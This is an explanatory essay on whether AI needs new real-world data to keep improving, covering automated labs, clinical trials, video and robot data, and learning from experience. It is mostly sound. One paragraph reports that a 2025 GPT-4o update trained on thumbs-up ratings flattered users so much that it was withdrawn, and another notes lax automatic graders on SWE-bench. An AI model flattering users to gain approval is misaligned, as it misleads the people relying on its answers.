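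Periodic plans to use these results for reinforcement learning. A model would propose an experiment, and its score would depend on the measurement instead of on human approval or a known answer. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* says that the company's main goal is a high-temperature superconductor. In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*, Rohan Pandey of Periodic argues that AI can't keep improving itself just by rewriting its own programs, because it will also need better chips and more energy, which depend on physical research.

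The argument about missing facts is sound, and the evidence on predicting experiments supports it. The amount of data is less impressive, because a lab can collect many X-ray images and still leave chemists unsure which compound they made, as with four of the A-Lab's samples. The useful measure is how much the data reduce uncertainty about the question being studied.

Reinforcement learning also needs many attempts. The 80,000 checks would take the battery company 22 years and the A-Lab more than ten. Ginkgo's robots, which tested about 200 mixtures a day, could do that many in about 13 months. Training on physical results therefore looks practical for experiments on small drops of liquid, but much harder for those on powders that need hours in a furnace.

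Periodic's public case still consists mostly of this plan and its founders' earlier work. The company raised $300 million in its first funding round, according to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M*. That shows investors find the plan plausible, but it is no evidence that the plan works.

Lila Sciences, a company near Boston, has announced more results. Its *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026) reports that the company has made and tested more than 950,000 versions of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. Cells with one version were making as much of a hormone on day 15 as cells with a standard version made on day two. The company also says another version, which turns immune cells into a treatment inside the body, outperformed a benchmark in monkeys. Its *The Future of Discovery* also reports hundreds of antibodies and other molecules,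 cheaper catalysts for making hydrogen, and a material for capturing carbon.

These are the company's own summaries. To judge the monkey result, for example, outsiders would need to know how many animals the company tested, which benchmark it used and how long the effect lasted. Amazon committed up to $100 million to a project with Lila in December 2026, according to Newsroom America, but this is also funding rather than evidence of results.

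Public laboratories have so far made their work easier to check. The A-Lab team published its X-ray data, which let outside chemists find the problems. The US government's $5 billion Genesis Mission is too new to judge. In July 2026, it gave awards to 278 teams out of about 5,000 applicants, as Chemical Processing's *AI Accelerates Search For Higher-Temperature Superconductors* reports. One team at Tulane University has nine months and $750,000 to show that AI can speed up the search for superconductors, so its first phase won't end until about April 2027.

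### What limits the pace?

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of biology is iteration, meaning repeated rounds of experiments, and that automated laboratories remove it. That is only partly true, because some rounds take years. The table shows how many rounds would fit into a year if each had to wait for the last one to finish:

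| Experiment | Time for one round | Most rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A powder in the A-Lab's furnace | 4 hours | 2,190 |
| The battery company's pellet | 12 hours | 730 |
| Ginkgo's protein mixtures | 20 hours | 438 |
| A battery ageing for a year at normal speed | 1 year | 1 |
| A successful drug, from first human trial to approval | about 10 years | 0.1 |

More machines can run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes just as long. This isn't always a problem. The company could plan all ten perfect bottle tests in advance and run them on the same day, because no mixture has to depend on an earlier result. It can't do that when the first result determines which question to ask next.

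Cutting the waiting time can also make results worse. The A-Lab kept its samples hot for only four hours, and slow reactions caused 11 of its 17 clear failures. When the team reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more of the compounds formed.

In the faster kinds of experiment, equipment and people often cause more delay than the reaction does. Ginkgo's 20-hour reactions would have allowed more than 200 rounds in six months, but the team completed only six. Each round included dozens of plates, and people had to prepare the ingredients and fix problems between rounds. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes waited up to 30 hours. New kinds of measurement add a longer delay, because developing and tuning a test often takes months, according to Michelle Lee, who heads Medra, a company that builds automated laboratories.

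The cost of an experiment varies even more. At Smith and colleagues' prices, the ingredients for one well of their cheapest mixture cost less than three cents, not counting the plates, robots and staff. In 2018, Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated that the typical trial supporting a new drug's approval in the United States cost $19 million. Better software can make such a trial more likely to succeed, but a laboratory still couldn't run it thousands of times.

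Trials in people are slow partly because a treatment's effects take time to appear. Doctors sometimes save time by measuring an early sign, such as a tumour's size or a heart rhythm, but a treatment can improve that sign and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. When researchers later tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

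### Would these limits stop fast progress?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei gave the best-known argument that slow experiments wouldn't prevent rapid scientific progress. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He accepts that cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, that some data are missing, that some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, and that laws and physics impose limits. But he still predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

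His argument depends on AI doing the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and inventing instruments, and not just analysing existing data. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. He therefore expects that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

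He gives CRISPR as an example of a discovery that waited for someone to think of it. Scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. But part of the delay was due to missing evidence. Before researchers could see in 2005 that the bacteria were storing pieces of virus DNA, public databases had to contain enough of it. Two years later, Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues had to run experiments to show that these pieces protect bacteria from viruses. A smarter reader might have saved several years, but probably not all 25.

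Amodei's point about clinical trials is stronger. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so doctors need huge trials to detect the benefit. A standard rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is:

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average death rate of the two groups, and d is the difference between their death rates. A trial of this size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Baricitinib lowered the death rate of Covid-19 patients from 14 to 12 per cent, and detecting that effect takes about 4,500 patients per group, slightly more than the RECOVERY trial had. If a drug halved the death rate to 7 per cent, about 300 patients per group would be enough. So if AI designed much better drugs, it could shorten trials by reducing the number of patients they need, even if patients recovered no faster.

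But a smaller trial can't speed up the appearance of a side effect that takes five years to develop, and it could miss rare ones. Researchers have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. Regulators could approve a very effective drug first and keep watching for harm afterwards, as they did with the Covid-19 vaccines, but they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which a model can't settle by calculation.

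Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. Much stronger AI might find some that people haven't imagined. DNA sequencing is a good precedent. The first human genome took an international project 13 years, and a machine can now sequence one in about a day. But we don't know how soon anyone will find such shortcuts, or whether one exists for a side effect that takes ten years to appear.

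The history of drug development is the best evidence that faster testing alone is not enough. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, sequencing, chemical synthesis and automated testing became far faster. If testing more candidates were enough, drugs should have become cheaper to discover.

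In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients can be worth more than running ten or even a hundred times as many tests. This follows the logic of the data processing inequality. If cells in a dish reveal little about a disease in people, a robot that tests a million dishes will mostly produce information about cells in dishes. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects breakthroughs to come from industrialized trial and error, but that will only work if the trials measure what researchers need to know.

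Amodei's reasonable answer is that he expects AI to invent better tests as well as run more of them. It might find a way to learn from cells what researchers now have to learn from animals. But researchers would still have to check that the new test predicts what happens to patients. For some diseases they could do this with samples and results from old trials, perhaps in only weeks. For a slow disease like Alzheimer's, or a kind of treatment that nobody has tried, they may have to wait years for the first patients' results.

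## Can sensors, robots and everyday use supply the missing data?

New measurements can also come from outside laboratories. Cameras and other sensors already record far more than people write down. Robots can record what happens when they move something, and companies can record what people do with an AI system's answers. These records might capture some practical knowledge that text leaves out, such as how finely a chemist grinds a powder.

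### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun's comparison has changed a lot since the version Nature described, in which a four-year-old had taken in 50 times as much data as a language model. In 2024 he assumed that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a set of lecture slides, uses a tenth of that rate, with two million nerve fibres carrying about one byte a second each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

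16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes seen by age four | 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes | 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes |
| Bytes of text | 2 × 10^13 | 0.9 × 10^14 |
| Child's bytes ÷ text bytes | 50 | 1.2 |

The lower rate fits the research better. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, gives a rate of about 10 million bits a second for a human retina, or 2.5 million bytes a second for two eyes. At that rate the child takes in 1.4 × 10^14 bytes. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens come to the same total at Epoch AI's four bytes per token. Vision no longer provides much more data than text, so LeCun's case now depends on it providing a different kind.

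Bytes are also a poor measure of learning, because much of what a child sees is repetitive. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so each byte of text may hold more knowledge than a byte of vision. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human senses gather about a billion bits a second, but that a person's overall throughput is only about ten. Ten bits a second for 16,000 hours is 72 million bytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's total. Other researchers dispute the ten-bit figure, and a child may learn much that doesn't show in their behavior.

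*Data-hungry World Models*, an article from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that LeCun counts redundancy as an advantage of video. A model can learn to predict a hidden part of a scene only if the visible parts contain some information about it. If a ball rolls behind a box and comes out on the other side in thousands of clips, the repetition teaches the model that the ball still exists while it is hidden. It is harder to argue that noise is useful, and noise made up almost all of the information in Finzi and colleagues' images.

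Blind children's vocabularies show that the amount of sensory data a child receives is a poor guide to how much the child learns. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* includes older estimates that put vision at 10 million bits a second, touch at one million, and hearing and smell at 100,000. By those figures, a blind child takes in about a tenth as much sensory data as a sighted one. But *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) compared 40 children blind from birth with 6,574 sighted children and found that the blind children's vocabularies were only about half a year behind on average.

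In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue", than sighted children with equally large vocabularies. But they also describe an experiment in which blind and sighted adults gave almost identical ratings of the similarity in meaning between words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Sight seems to speed up learning without being essential. This doesn't show that text alone is enough, because blind children also handle objects, move around and talk to people.

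### What have models learned from video?

Video is plentiful: LeCun estimates that people upload as many hours of it to YouTube in 30 minutes as a child is awake in four years. But video is harder for models to learn from than text, because a language model can give a probability to every possible next token, while nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains that a model that tries to predict the pixels tends to produce a blurry average.

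*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses LeCun's alternative, called JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers. A second network uses the numbers for the visible part of a scene to predict the numbers for the hidden part. The encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as how every leaf on a tree will move. The training method has to prevent the encoder from producing the same numbers for every scene, which would make prediction easy but useless.

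In February 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested a JEPA model on pairs of clips, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one set of simple scenes, the model's prediction error was larger for the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs. Models that predicted pixels did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

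More complicated scenes were much harder for models. Later that year, Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta released IntPhys 2, which has similar tricks in more realistic settings. Most models scored about 50 per cent, while people got nearly every pair right.

Video-generating models improved during 2025 from a low level. In the Physics-IQ test, a model sees the start of a filmed event, such as one object knocking over another, and generates the rest. A score of 100 means the result matches the real film as closely as a second recording of the same event would. In January 2025, none of the models that Saman Motamed and colleagues tested reached 30. In April, the company Sand AI reported 56 for its model Magi-1. In March 2026, a newer JEPA model, LeWorldModel, also had larger errors on impossible events than on possible ones, but its tests used simple simulated tasks.

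V-JEPA 2, a model released in June 2025, is better evidence that training on video can help a model control robots. Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on just 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent.

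V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, so a shortage of video can't be why it is so much clumsier than a child. One difference is that children choose where to look and push things to see whether they fall, so much of what they see results from their own small experiments.

Other sensors collect a lot of data without testing anything on purpose. LeCun cites the Airbus A380, which has 25,000 sensors. If each one took a thousand two-byte readings a second, a single plane would match the child's total in less than a month, but nearly all of the data would come from uneventful flying. The battery company could log the temperature and voltage of every battery it sold. With 100,000 batteries, it would collect 100,000 years of ageing data in one year, far more than any laboratory could. But it could collect this data only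 after selling the batteries, and it would still have to separate the effects of a hot climate from those of the habits of people who live in one.

### How much robot data is there?

Robot recordings include the command that the robot sent to each joint, which ordinary video lacks. Most come from people steering a robot by remote control or wearing equipment that records their hands, so an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time. The largest public collections hold about a million episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. Generalist AI, a start-up, has reported a much larger private collection.

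| Collection | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | more than 1 million episodes from 22 kinds of robot |
| DROID | 2024 | 76,000 episodes, 350 hours |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | about 1 million episodes, 3,000 hours |
| Generalist AI | November 2025 | 270,000 hours |

In 2025 the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg described a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist AI's 270,000 hours amount to 31 years, about 3,000 times less. The company said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years would take nearly 1,700 years, but if the rate doubled every year it would take about eleven. The comparison is rough, since a model doesn't learn the same amount from an hour of reading as from an hour of folding towels.

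Robots may not need to close the gap, because the variety of their training data matters more than the number of hours recorded. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks. Robots kept getting better at working in unfamiliar places as the team added new rooms and objects, while more demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. For two tasks, four people gathered enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time in new rooms with new objects.

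In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 on robots that tidy homes. After training in about 100 places, the model did nearly as well in a new one as a model that had trained there. Only 2.4 per cent of the examples in its first stage of training came from mobile robots doing household tasks. The rest included data from other kinds of robot and images with text from the web. Leaving out the other robots' data made the model clearly worse.

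Simulated data can supplement real recordings. Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues reported in 2025 that it improved performance on real tasks by 38 per cent on average, even when the simulation differed noticeably from reality. But robots can remain unreliable even after a lot of simulated practice. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and it solved a Rubik's cube from the hardest starting positions only 20 per cent of the time. A chemist's powder would be harder to simulate than a cube, because the simulator would have to predict how millions of damp grains stick together.

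### The "Era of Experience"

A robot that learns from people's demonstrations is still copying people. Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that such copying limits what AI can achieve. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

They think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that existing data can't contain breakthroughs nobody has made. Human ratings are also limiting, because if experts score plans before anyone tries them, a model learns to avoid good plans that look bad to experts. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a move the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators took the move for a mistake, but it later proved to be a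 key to winning the game.

Silver and Sutton want AI to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after it acts. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps, while a language tutor's could be the user's exam results. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit each user's goal, and gradually adjust its choices based on the user's satisfaction. That way, a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning by trial and error.

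Silver and Sutton's best example of going beyond human data is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A proof checker responds quickly and is almost never wrong, but this is rarely true of rewards from the outside world. For a system that works on global warming, Silver and Sutton suggest carbon dioxide levels as a possible reward. The system would have to wait years to see a change, and couldn't tell its own effect from everyone else's.

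The limit on copying is also less strict than they suggest. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on chess games between players rated 1,000 or below, and it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the most common move in each position can avoid many of them. This only helps with mistakes the players don't share. An ordinary club player is rated about 1,500, and AlphaZero reached a far higher level by playing against itself.

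The proposal for combining rewards is the least developed part. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which measurements should count or what to do when two conflict. Relying on user satisfaction to settle this is risky. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days, and the company later said the ratings were probably part of the cause.

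Silver and Sutton accept that nobody can guarantee the rewards will match what people want, but they expect trial and error to correct many of the mistakes. Trial and error can fix a bad fitness plan, but it works much less well for irreversible mistakes. They also point out that learning from physical experience takes time, which might naturally limit how fast AI could improve itself.

### What has Ineffable Intelligence shown?

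Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue this idea at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government fund, has also invested and is offering the company time on the country's largest AI supercomputers.

Neither Kahn's September article nor the fund's announcement describes anything Ineffable has built or tested. Kahn reports six senior hires, most of them from DeepMind, and a deal with Google Cloud for computing power. Ineffable confirmed the hires but declined to comment further. The achievements Sovereign AI mentions (AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof) all come from Silver's time at DeepMind. They are good evidence that he can build systems that learn from experience when the rules are clear, but Ineffable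 set out to build systems that can do so when the rules are unclear.

### Reed's argument about practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed agrees that AI needs experience but thinks it will be slow and expensive to get. The essay responds to people who expect AI to surpass humans at everything soon after it automates AI research. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

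Reed argues that most tasks take practice to learn, and that AI companies have nothing to practise on for most of them. The web has plenty of advice about negotiating a deal or running a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Training a model on the advice, he writes, is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because published code is the work itself, and he thinks this helps explain why models have improved at it so quickly. He concludes that AI will become good at most other work only as companies start using it widely and share the resulting data.

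He admits that this is partly a guess. It is also too broad, because contracts, translations and mathematical proofs are records of work as much as code is. And sometimes a description is enough. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. But no instructions could teach a robot how grinding a powder feels as completely as a grammar book describes a language.

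### Would more efficient learning be enough?

Reed argues that even a huge improvement in efficiency is useless if there are no relevant data at all. This is his answer to the most obvious objection, that AI could come to need much less data.

That depends on what counts as relevant. LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The teenager has no driving data at first, but has spent 17 years walking, watching traffic and judging distances. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot recordings because it had already learned from a million hours of other video. So Reed's argument depends on how much training on one kind of task helps with another, and the evidence on this is mixed:

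- **Mathematics to other subjects.** Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that were good at mathematics hadn't improved much elsewhere. The method mattered, though. When they trained the same model only on mathematics, reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, while copying worked solutions often made the model worse at them.
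- **Poker to mathematics.** Bo Liu and colleagues (2025) had a small model play a very simple form of poker against itself. Its scores on mathematics tests rose by 8.6 per cent, although it had practised no mathematics.
- **Random rewards.** Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) gave a related model random rewards for its answers to mathematics problems, and its score on one test still rose by 21 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29. Some apparent transfer may therefore come from training that brings out what a model already knew.
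- **One robot to another.** π0.5 benefited from data that came from quite different robots.

Reed wrote that he hadn't seen any compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes. These results suggest that it does to some extent, especially between subjects that both need careful reasoning in text. They don't show that training in mathematics or programming would teach a model to manage a factory. Nobody has run that test, and it would be hard to agree on how to score it.

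### Can a company simulate practice?

One of Reed's two objections to simulation is that a developer can't tell whether practice is working without access to the real task. As evidence, he reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. If graders are that unreliable for code, they are likely to be worse for management or politics.

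His other objection is that some of the data don't exist yet. Nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until they can buy it, and he thinks no simulator, however intelligent, could predict this. That is too strong as a general rule. GPT-4 was good at predicting the results of survey experiments, even unpublished ones, so models can already simulate some human reactions. But survey respondents don't have to spend money, and it is harder to predict what people will pay for, especially when competitors change their prices in response.

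AI-generated worlds are also still short. CNIL's *From language models to world models* reports that AI models that generate playable game scenes can keep them going for only a minute or two, while many real tasks take weeks. Physics simulators can run for much longer, but somebody has to write the rules, which is possible for how a robot's legs move but much harder for how a company's customers behave.

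### Learning on the job

People usually cope with new work by learning as they go. If AI could do the same, it wouldn't need to practise everything beforehand. Reed doubts that developers could perfect a way for AI to learn on the job in a data centre, because they would need varied real problems to test it on. Even if they succeeded, much of his point would stand, because the AI would have to start doing a job before it could learn from it.

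Cursor, a program for writing code, already collects data from everyday use. It suggests the next edit and records whether the programmer accepts it. In September 2025 the company said it was handling more than 400 million of these requests a day and releasing retrained versions of its model several times a day. One new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 per cent more often. Few tasks give such a quick and clear signal, and even this signal measures only whether a programmer liked the suggestion, not whether the code worked a month later.

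Chatbots collect far more text but less information about results. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues reported that people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. At a guessed 100 tokens per message, that would be 94 trillion tokens a year, nearly as much as all the distinct usable text in Epoch AI's estimate. But a chemist who asks how to stop a pellet cracking often doesn't come back to report whether the advice worked. Many of the messages are also private, and some customers forbid companies to train on theirs.

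Developers need access to the work itself to get records of how tasks turn out, and Reed expects the companies that own such records to have more bargaining power than they realize. He says an AI company could avoid depending on them by building its own factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would still be slow and expensive, but the robot experiments suggest that it might be faster and cheaper than he fears. π0.5 needed training data from about 100 places, not millions, and once one robot has learned a task, its developer can copy what it learned to every other robot of the same kind.

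The battery company could start by recording its own chemists. Cameras above the bench and a sensor in the mortar would record how hard and how long each person grinds, and the conductivity test would show which batches worked. The company could also log the humidity this time. With a few months of these records, a robot might learn most of what the published recipe leaves out, without any wider use of AI in the economy. Reed's argument is much stronger when it comes to selling the battery, because only customers can show how they will treat it.
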